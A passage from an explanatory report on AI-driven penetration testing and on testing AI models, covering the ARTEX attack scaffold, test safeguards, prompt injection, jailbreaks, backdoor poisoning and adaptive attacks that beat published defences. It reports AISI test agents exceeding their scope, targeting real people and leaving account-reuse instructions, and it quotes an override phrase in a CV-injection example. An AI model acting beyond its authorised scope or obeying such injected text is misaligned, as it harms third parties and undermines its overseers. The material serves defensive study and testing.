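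Both companies have an interest in how the public sees the incident. Cathedral sells security services to US government agencies, and Anthropic has its reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the *Post* and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. That can be true even if Cathedral broke the rules, because permission does not affect whether a finding is valid. A complete log of the agents' actions, which a scaffold can keep automatically, would show whether Cathedral had left anything out.

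### ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source scaffold for penetration testing. The user describes a goal in plain language, and agents carry out the attack with whichever language model the user has connected. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026, by most accounts. *The Wall Street Journal* identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer.

On 13 November the FBI warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using ARTEX to attack organisations around the world. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the alert, which links ARTEX to the theft of personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. People still choose the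 targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises a second FBI notice from December.

Less is certain about the attack on the European Commission. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesperson confirmed that staff detected an attack on 22 October, that it involved a publicly available AI tool, and that investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly. The spokesperson did not name the tool. POLITICO reported that it was ARTEX and that the attack disrupted payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission says it took several services offline to protect them, so its own response may have caused some of that disruption.

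ARTEX is now so well known that people may be too quick to suspect it. An FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to a series of prominent computer failures in mid-November, including an outage of Microsoft's Outlook email service (*Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions*, 2026).

*AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre tested ARTEX under controlled conditions on a two-month-old version of GitLab, a program for storing source code, with publicly known flaws. ARTEX took over the server in about 35 minutes for roughly €2 in model fees. It used a Chinese model with its safety restrictions removed.

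The 35 minutes exclude the time ARTEX spent trying to identify the exact version of GitLab, which proved difficult. The agency also used only one model and two targets. The second target, a training website with deliberate flaws, took about a minute. The test is good evidence that an attacker who knows what an outdated server is running can break into it quickly and cheaply. It is much weaker evidence about well-maintained networks, and the agency says that results in real attacks are mixed and that existing security measures still work.

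The agency tested isolated machines that it controlled. In September an intruder attacked the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about security flaws. Investigators concluded that the intruder was probably using ARTEX too. The group's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the break-in, but no volunteer looked at it until the middle of the night, more than seven hours later.

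In October, ARTEX's developer said that the tool was only for study and for tests with permission, and denied any part in the attacks. The tool cannot enforce that limit, because a program on the user's own computer cannot reliably check who owns the target. The developer withdrew the public code on 8 October, after people had copied it more than 12,000 times. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

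### Safeguards during a test

Network controls can enforce an agent's written scope by limiting which systems it can reach. Larkfield could allow traffic from the agent's machine only to the web server and the office network, and block the payroll system. AISI is now adding detailed controls of this kind to its ranges, and requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access.

Once the agent controls Larkfield's web server, it can send traffic from there, so a firewall around the agent's own machine is not enough. The scaffold should also check the target of each requested action against a list of permitted systems, using ordinary software that the model cannot change. The web server needs limits on outgoing connections too.

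Somebody also has to watch the test as it happens, as the researchers did with ARTEMIS. In AISI's July incident, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until a general security alert on 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI has since started to introduce monitoring that can flag or block an action during an evaluation. This monitoring can help an observer follow several agents, but a person has to be on duty to respond to its alerts.

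The observer needs a way to stop the agent that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, such as cutting its network connection and cancelling its credentials. This must also stop any helper agents and any programs the agent has started on other machines. Larkfield's staff should be able to do this without first contacting the testing firm.

Passwords that the agent finds need particular care. The backup account's password might also work on Larkfield's payroll system, but a working password doesn't give the agent permission to log in. If the scaffold keeps the credential records that Markovic's reviewers recommend, it can block logins outside the scope, and Larkfield will know which passwords to change after the test.

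Finally, the testers have to remove the accounts, files and programs that the agent created and restore any settings it changed. A forgotten administrator account on Larkfield's network would give an intruder an easy way in. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove this material and notify the users the agents had contacted.

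Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break the rules, and now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Nobody can guarantee that for a real network, so the instructions should make clear that "no way in found" is a valid result.

### Open tools and restricted models

Lin and colleagues published ARTEMIS partly to give more defenders access to AI security tools. A company like Larkfield might not be able to afford frequent professional tests but could pay a few dollars in model fees. Open code also lets other researchers repeat an experiment and find mistakes in it.

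ARTEX shows the risk of this approach. It was also meant for authorised testing, but attackers were using it within weeks, and withdrawing the code did not stop them. The FBI says it lets people with little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once. A developer worried about misuse therefore has to decide before publication, because little can be done afterwards.

Supporters of open release can reply that ARTEX gave attackers few new abilities. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Britain's NCSC that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC also names five similar frameworks, so attackers would have had alternatives. If the weaknesses are familiar, system owners can use the same tools to find and repair them before attackers exploit them.

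This reply is only partly convincing. NCSC also says that these frameworks make attackers faster, more thorough and cheaper to run, which matters even if every technique is old. Its point about familiar weaknesses also has exceptions. According to YAC News, the intruder at the Dutch volunteer group used two previously unknown flaws in its helpdesk software.

Owners also benefit less than attackers from the same speed. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) summarises an argument by David Chismon of NCSC that attackers can clearly tell when an attack has worked and lose little when one fails. Defenders, however, change live systems, where a faulty repair can stop the business, so a person has to weigh each step. If an agent finds ten flaws in Larkfield's network overnight, an attacker could try to exploit them by morning, but Larkfield would still have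 to plan and test a repair for each.

Developers can also restrict access to the models, since every scaffold needs one. OpenAI does this with its vetting for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it, but nobody can withdraw code that people have already copied. The company can also check who a customer is, while the model can rely only on what the customer tells it.

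The main objection to restricting models is that today's attackers can manage without the restricted ones. The FBI found that cheap DeepSeek models were the most common choice in the ARTEX systems it analysed, partly because they showed no visible resistance to requests described as penetration testing. Such models may be good enough for an outdated server or a forgotten password, but might not be for a hardened network like Zero Energy, where even GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Restrictions could therefore delay the most difficult attacks, at least until openly available models catch up, but would do little to prevent the common ones.

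Vetting can also fail. Greig reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, which the groups then used for further theft. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview Breached*, a web article, reports unauthorised access to the model while it was still restricted. Honest users can cause trouble too. AISI was a trusted tester with special access when its agents targeted real people, so developers should check how applicants will contain a model as well as who they are.

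Strict vetting would probably exclude many small companies and volunteer groups. They could still benefit if an approved testing firm ran the model for them, though they would have to pay for the firm's staff and safeguards.

On this evidence, restricting the strongest models for a time makes sense, provided that defenders can get access through such firms. Owners would have more time before the most capable attacks become common, but they would have to use that time for repairs. NCSC says established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen from these tools so far.

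## What a vulnerability is when the target is an AI model

Suppose Larkfield adds a language-model assistant to its customer portal, with a system prompt that tells it to discuss only Larkfield's products and to show customers only their own orders. A network scan of the portal might list one more service but would otherwise look much the same as before. It could not show whether a customer can get the assistant to ignore its instructions.

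The argument for testing such an assistant by different methods has four premises:

1. Network testing looks for flaws that have a location, such as a service, a version, a setting or a piece of code.
2. A model's weaknesses lie in behaviour it learned in training, and attackers reach them through input that the system is supposed to accept.
3. The model receives its instructions and the data it works on in one stream of text.
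4. The model's outputs vary, and nobody can list all the possible inputs.

If these are true, testers have to send the model inputs and judge what comes back.

### Flaws with a location and flaws in behaviour

Every weakness in Larkfield's original network was in a particular place. The upload form had a mistake in its code, the nightly job had the wrong permissions, and the backup password was in a settings file. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), common flaws in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes like these, which a small change to the code often fixes. Scanners depend on this when they match version numbers to known flaws.

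A model's behaviour comes from its weights, often billions of them, which training adjusts together. If Larkfield's assistant stops following its instructions whenever a customer writes in verse, no single line of code is the cause. Sinha and colleagues note that it is often hard to work out why a model failed, even after seeing it happen. A firewall would not block the customer's message either, because the chat box is meant to receive text.

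A version number can still suggest, but not confirm, that a model is vulnerable, as with the old file-transfer program. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, notes that some jailbreaks target specific models or model families and that people often publish the ones that work. A tester who knows which model Larkfield uses can start with the jailbreaks published for it. But the developer may have strengthened the model since, and Larkfield's system prompt also affects how it responds.

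A tester without an ordinary program's source code also has to rely on inputs and outputs, but the vendor can read the code and find the mistake. Nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, including the company that trained it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

When a customer asks about an order, Larkfield's software combines the system prompt, the question, the order record and perhaps a product description. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.

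David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model may act on the sentence as an instruction.

Developers try to prevent this by marking which parts of the text are data and by training models to prioritize the operator's instructions. These methods can make attacks less likely to succeed, but they do not rule them out. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) attributes many security flaws in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

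### Fixed settings and endless inputs

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one, usually with some randomness. The same attack may therefore work once in 100 attempts, or 10 times, or 90, as Dane Sherrets of HackerOne explains in CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026). If an attack works only once in 100 attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly miss the vulnerability.

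Operators can remove most of this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. The same input should then give the same output, apart from small differences that can arise from how the hardware orders its arithmetic. Non-deterministic failures therefore depend largely on a setting the operator chooses, although *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) lists them as a basic difference between AI and traditional systems.

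Fixed settings make a finding easier to reproduce. They do not show what the model will do if the attacker changes a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token messages is:

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

Most of these messages are gibberish, but testers cannot ignore them. NIST describes attacks in which a program searches for text that makes a model more likely to comply with a forbidden request, and the text it finds may mean nothing to a person. Larkfield's assistant also receives order records and earlier messages, so two customers who type the same question rarely give the model the same full input.

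Ordinary programs can also receive more inputs than anyone could try, such as the endless variety of files that Larkfield's upload form would accept. But if the form's code checks only the file type, a tester can try one file of each type and be fairly confident about the rest. A model has no readable rule that sorts messages into groups and treats each group alike, so the number of possible inputs is a serious problem for testers. The fourth premise therefore holds only in part when the settings are fixed.

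### The comparison with SQL injection

Web testers have probed inputs and outputs for decades. The best-known flaw they look for this way is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Larkfield's portal might build a command by joining its own text to whatever a customer types in the order-number box. If the customer types text that the database runs as part of the command, they may be able to see or change other people's records.

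This flaw has a lot in common with prompt injection. In both, the attacker uses a permitted input and the system treats data as instructions. A custom-built website also has no version number to look up. NIST calls the two flaws similar. The objection is right that probing inputs is nothing new, and an experienced web tester already has many of the skills needed to test Larkfield's assistant.

David C nevertheless considers the comparison dangerous, because SQL injection has a reliable repair, the parameterised query. The portal sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the customer's text separately to fill the gap. The database treats any text in the gap as a value, so the repair covers every possible input, and a developer can confirm it by reading the code.

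Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks they may never have one. A filter can block a known phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword it in endless ways. Retesting can confirm that the cause of a SQL flaw has been removed, but retesting a model after more training or a new filter shows only that the tested attacks now fail or succeed less often.

David C recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with special privileges that an outsider can trick into using them on the outsider's behalf. Designers should assume that someone will trick the model and use ordinary software to limit what it can do. If the remaining risk is still too high, the task may not suit a language model.

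Some flaws outside AI also have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues give the examples of Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure but too widely used to replace. For such flaws, the industry blocks the attacks it knows about and adds layers of defence to make others harder. Engineers know which mechanism causes Spectre, but with an AI model they often know only that a certain input produced a bad output.

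Sinha and colleagues suggest recording each kind of unrepairable flaw as a class and each working case as a separate vulnerability, much as security staff distinguish a general type of programming error from a CVE entry for one product. For Larkfield, "the model is open to prompt injection" would name the class but give the company little to act on. "A customer can make the assistant show another customer's order" would be a finding, because it describes something the owner did not mean to allow.

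### The main kinds of attack on models

One of the two main reference works on these attacks is NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of the US taxonomy. It covers generative models, which produce text or images, and predictive models, which classify things or make forecasts. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls.

MITRE's catalogue, ATLAS, lists the techniques that attackers use and gives case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS is now updated monthly, and that a recent project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and expanded its coverage of language models and agents. ATLAS is therefore better for finding new techniques, while NIST's taxonomy is more useful for seeing how the kinds of attack are related.

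| Attack | What the attacker does | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions that override the operator's | A customer tells Larkfield's assistant to discuss poetry instead of products, and it does |
| Indirect prompt injection | Puts instructions in something the model will read | A supplier's product description makes the assistant end its answers with "marmalade" |
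| Jailbreak | Gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse | A model trained never to give away the end of a novel does so while playing the novelist |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the model misreads it | A few changed pixels make a photo app file a cat under "dogs" |
| Data extraction | Gets the model to reveal its training data or private text in its context | A model repeats an invented phone number that researchers put in its training data |
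| Model extraction | Sends queries to learn how the model works or to imitate it | A student sends photos to an apple-grading program and trains a copy on its replies |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or the model | Planted documents teach a model to switch to German when it sees a secret word |

MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* gives the ATLAS definition, which covers both direct and indirect injection. The attacker is the user in a direct injection, but in an indirect one the attacker may never interact with the system, and the victim may be a customer who only asked about a product. A tester therefore needs to know everything Larkfield's assistant reads, including text written by suppliers and other customers. The entry also notes that a prompt injection can give an attacker the first foothold in a larger intrusion.

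People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. NIST's previous edition treated jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompt injection. Willison called this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post from January 2024. The current edition uses the broader term "direct prompting attack" for both, although it still describes attackers "injecting" jailbreaks.

Prompt injection overrides the instructions a model is supposed to follow, while a jailbreak gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, whoever asks. The customer who gets Larkfield's assistant to discuss poetry has overridden Larkfield's instructions but hasn't jailbroken the model, because no developer trains a model to refuse to discuss poetry. A single message can do both. The distinction helps decide who should respond. Larkfield can limit the damage from an injection by restricting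 which records the assistant can reach, but only the developer can change what the model has learned to refuse.

Researchers studied evasion long before chatbots became common, mostly in programs that classify images. In one well-known case, small changes to stop signs made a program classify them as speed-limit signs. The altered sign contains no instruction, which distinguishes evasion from prompt injection. The ATLAS definition, in MITRE D3FEND's *Evade AI Model*, is broader and includes deepfakes that get past a face-recognition login.

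Data extraction works better when the attacker already knows part of the text. NIST cites researchers who recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence and letting it continue. The invented phone number in the table is a "canary", a recognisable string that researchers add to training data to measure how much the model memorises. Attackers can also extract system prompts. A small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and data.

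NIST reports that model extraction cannot produce an exact copy of a model, but that an attacker can try to build one that performs about as well. Researchers have used queries to recover one layer of commercial language models. Attackers often use what they learn to prepare other attacks, many of which work better with knowledge of the model's internals.

Poisoning differs from the others because the attacker usually acts before the test begins. Larkfield's testers can type an injection into the chat box, but they cannot watch the training data being poisoned and can only look for the effects.

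### Secret triggers that probing can miss

A tester may not see those effects. A backdoor, for example, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines how much poisoned text an attacker needs to plant one. The researchers came mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

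The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with three runs of each configuration. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

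The test compared the perplexity of a model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 counted as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

In this study, the success of the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The same 250 documents were enough for the smallest models and for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. In the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

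Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German. They also poisoned the later training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The resulting model complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present but refused the same requests without it. This version is the most worrying for a tester because the model would pass an ordinary test of its refusals.

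Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. If it consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, and trying a thousand per second would take more than 30,000 years. Souly and colleagues tried strings that resembled the trigger, and the models generally behaved normally, so a tester would usually see no sign of being close. Fixed settings do not help, because the tester still never sends the trigger.

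The study's largest model is small by current standards, and the number of documents might not stay constant for much larger ones. The models trained from scratch learned only to produce gibberish, which is simpler than a task like leaking a customer's data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, but owners cannot rely on that, because NIST cites other backdoors that survived later training, including safety training.

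Getting 250 documents into a training set may not be difficult. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, and NIST describes how an attacker could buy expired domains that a published dataset still links to, then replace their contents.

Ordinary software can have backdoors too, such as a secret password that no outside test would guess, but an auditor who reads the source code has a reasonable chance of finding it. NIST says detecting backdoors in models needs new approaches, and lists research on recognising them in a model's internal workings and on catching triggers as they arrive. Developers can also check that downloaded files match the originals and filter training data, although poisoned text is hard to find in so much data.

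Larkfield could do little of this with a model it rents from another company. It could ask where the model came from and follow NIST's advice to treat the model as an untrusted component. If ordinary software limits the assistant to the logged-in customer's orders, a hidden trigger cannot make it reveal anyone else's.

### Is AI red teaming a form of penetration testing?

Practitioners disagree about whether AI red teaming is penetration testing, red teaming in the older sense, or neither. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to early nineteenth-century Prussian war games, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American military planners used it for the Soviet side in Cold War exercises, and the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer systems in the 1980s.

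The term "red teaming" spread in AI after a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023. Thousands of people tried to make eight language models misbehave, for instance by giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that experts consider this kind of prompting closer to stress testing than to red teaming in cybersecurity, since it may not involve breaking into anything.

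Others make related criticisms. In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, Matteo admits to marketing automated tools as AI red teaming. Matteo writes that red-team exercises in cybersecurity are often unannounced and test whether the defenders notice and respond. Sending prompts to a model does not test that. Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming should begin before anyone builds the system, with questions such as whether the problem needs AI at all.

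Some practitioners do see AI red teaming as a form of penetration testing. An opinion article in SecurityBrief calls automated AI red teaming "automated penetration testing for LLM-backed systems" because the process starts from a likely attacker, tries known attacks and uses the results to guide repairs. HackerOne's *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers* uses the term AI red teaming only for people attacking applications that contain AI, and classes jailbreak tests of a model on its own as safety research. HackerOne runs a platform for security testers, so this definition also suits its business.

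Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should become a branch of red teaming in cybersecurity. They draw on a literature review in which none of the 69 papers on conventional red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported scanning or vulnerability analysis. Real attackers take the easiest route, through either the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one may miss that route.

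The opposing view, which Sinha and colleagues also describe, is that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own bug bounties and centres for reporting flaws. Microsoft's experience gives this view some support. According to CSO Online, the company's AI red team had to rebuild its tools for language models and now includes a psychologist, a linguist and a bioweapons specialist. It remains separate from Microsoft's conventional red team, but the two work together more closely now that they test agents.

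Much of this disagreement comes from using one name for different jobs. A tester who gets Larkfield's assistant to show another customer's order has broken into a system, so an authorised attempt to do that is a penetration test. Getting a standalone model to write an insult gives nobody access to anything, although its developer may still want to know about it. Air Canada had a different problem. Its chatbot invented a refund policy without anyone attacking it, and the airline was held responsible after a customer relied on the policy.

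All three could be called AI red teaming, so a buyer cannot tell from the name what a test will cover. SpecterOps' *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) argues that most of the risk in companies' AI systems comes from familiar security failures, which now matter more because the systems have wider access. OWASP's *AI security testing* recommends combining AI red teaming with conventional application testing. Larkfield's contract should therefore state whether the testers will examine the model, the portal around it or both, and what they will count as a finding.

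## How an AI system is tested through its inputs and outputs

Before anyone attacks Larkfield's assistant, the testers have to write down what counts as a failure, such as the assistant showing a logged-in customer another customer's order. Anyone who reads the transcript can then check whether that failure occurred.

The testers also have to say what the imagined attacker can see and do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms white-box and black-box to models. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its output, which may be text alone or may include the probability of each possible token. Larkfield's customers see only the text. The testers should also note how many messages an attacker can send, and whether the attacker can edit anything else the assistant reads, such as a product description.

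Harguess and Ward advise running such tests on a copy of the system to avoid damaging the live one or exposing customers' data. The copy needs the same model version, system prompt and settings as the original. Small differences are easy to miss. Gray Swan, which co-ran the ARTEMIS study, discovered in 2026 that some of its published results for Claude models "without thinking" came from runs in which the models had reasoned before answering, because a default setting had changed.

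The tester then prepares test cases, each of which combines a forbidden outcome with a situation. One might begin with a question about a delivery and another with a complaint. The set should also include harmless requests, since an assistant that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a test with 61 malicious requests to a coding agent and 61 acceptable ones, each run ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the acceptable ones.

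### Producing the attempts

A person can write attacks by hand, reading each reply before deciding what to try next. This is slow, but the tester can respond to anything unexpected.

Testers work faster with templates. A template is a fixed piece of text with a gap for the forbidden request, and a program fills the gap with each test case in turn. The program can also translate or encode the result to get past simple filters.

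Optimisation programs repeatedly change the text of an attack and keep the changes that bring the model closer to failing. With white-box access, a program can calculate from the weights which changes are likely to help. Nasr and colleagues consider these calculations unreliable for language models, because text changes a whole token at a time and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect. Attacks that use them can also need many queries. GCG, a well-known method, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce 20 tokens.

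An attacking model is a language model that writes an attempt, reads the target's reply and rewrites the attempt. It can carry on a long conversation, as a human attacker would, and repeat the process thousands of times. Some developers also train the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each success.

Two open-source tools automate much of this work. NVIDIA's Garak resembles a vulnerability scanner. It sends each attack in its collections of known attacks to the model several times, checks the replies and reports how often each kind of attack worked. Microsoft's PyRIT is more modular. Testers connect it to their system and choose the goals, the ways of rewriting prompts, the attacking model and the judge. PyRIT then runs the conversations and stores the results. Neither tool can determine which outcomes would matter to Larkfield.

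### What a success rate means

The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its stated goal. The rate means little without the number of attempts, because repeating an attack raises the chance that it works at least once. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

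Real attack attempts are seldom independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for a model from late 2025. Strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the figures would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The actual figures are probably lower because 4.7% is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Repeated attempts soon break the easy ones and then make slow progress on the rest.

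Very different systems can have the same average attack success rate. Suppose Larkfield's testers try 50 attacks 20 times each and succeed in 20 of the 1,000 runs, a rate of 2%. Every attack might work about once in 50 tries, or one attack might work every time and the other 49 never. In the second case, anyone who finds that attack can read other customers' orders at will. Testers should therefore report how many attacks or scenarios produced at least one success, as well as the overall success rate.

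Testers should also report how uncertain the success rate is. If the 1,000 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3% to 3.1%. If all the successes came from one attack, the uncertainty is larger, because the result depends on whether the testers happened to include that attack among their 50.

Even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate remains uncertain. After *n* independent trials without a success, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 trials. If the true rate were 1%, testers would see 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This limit applies only to the attacks they tried, so a new kind of attack may succeed on the first attempt.

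The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent, with Anthropic's safeguards, failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if these were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of situations where an attack succeeds would be about 2.3%. The result is very good, but 129 scenarios are too few to support the headline.

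### Errors by the judge

The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. People are too slow to read hundreds of thousands of replies, so testers often use a language model as the judge, although it makes mistakes.

A judge's mistakes matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose 2% of an assistant's outputs are failures, and the judge catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 3% of the acceptable outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge correctly flags 180 of the 200 failures and wrongly flags 294 of the 9,800 acceptable outputs. Only 180 of its 474 flags, or about 38%, are correct.

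The measured success rate would be 4.7%, more than twice the true one. If the testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected failure rate is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02. To learn the judge's error rates, people have to check a sample of the outputs, including some that the judge passed. As models improve and true failures become rarer, the correction becomes less reliable because almost everything the judge flags is a false alarm.

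An automated attacker that earns points whenever a judging model reports a success may learn to produce replies that fool the judge instead of replies that do harm. Nasr and colleagues warn that judging models have the same weaknesses as the models they judge, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Larkfield can avoid much of this by choosing an outcome that ordinary software can check. The testers could add an invented customer whose order number appears nowhere else, then search the assistant's replies for that number. The search would almost never raise a false alarm, but it could miss a leak, for example if the assistant wrote the number in words. Someone should therefore also read a sample of the replies.

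### Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks

Running a collection of known attacks against every new model takes little effort and gives results that are easy to repeat and compare, but it can make a model look more secure than it is. Developers can train their models on published attacks or write filters for them, and the attacks usually became known because they worked on older models. A real attacker can also see that an attack has failed and change it.

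An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to retest 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

The automated attacks all used the same loop. A program proposed several candidate attacks, scored the target's responses, selected the best and used them to update how it proposed the next ones. One version relied on calculations from the weights, one used reinforcement learning, and in the third a language model altered promising attacks and kept the best. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

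Some of the defences added text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the input to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate was as low as 1% on a standard set of fixed attacks, but above 95% against both defences with the adaptive search.

Other defences trained the model on examples of attacks. Against one of these, MetaSecAlign, attacks from the fixed set succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against another, Circuit Breakers. Training on a fixed collection of attacks had apparently taught the models to resist little beyond that collection.

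A third group put a separate detector in front of the model to recognise malicious text. Adaptive attacks beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions, so a stricter detector would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text.

A defence called MELON was easier to get past when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs lead to the same action, the instruction for it probably came from the material rather than the user. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time when the researchers gave it a full description.

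Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that determined attackers can beat these defences, but not how much computing power they would need. They also tested each defence under its own conditions, so the percentages are a poor way to rank the defences. They still see some use for detectors, which are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

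Later evidence for this comes from AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, which reported in June on automated jailbreak tests of leading models. Template attacks, such as codes, ciphers and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after each refusal. A tester who had used only the templates would have concluded that these models were nearly secure.

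Fixed test sets are still useful for checking that a repaired weakness has not returned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this kind of check alongside tests in which an attacker adapts to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes an adaptive test only if it gives no harmful help in any of the permitted attempts. For these tests, OpenAI used attackers that had played no part in training the model. Otherwise, a good score might only mean that the model had learned to resist the attackers it was trained against.

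### A public competition with 1.8 million attempts

Competitions can test a system against many adaptive attackers at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan held with AISI's support from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models for a share of $171,800 in prize money. They did not know which model they were attacking.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. In each, an agent had a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants had to make it break a particular rule, for example by revealing another patient's medical records or buying something illegal. New scenarios appeared each week. Participants could use direct prompt injection or, in some scenarios, indirect injection.

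In one competition, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI models to break rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke every type of rule at least once. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the published average is 12.7% because the researchers divided by the number of user sessions instead of attempts. Readers comparing success rates from different tests need to check what the successes were divided by.

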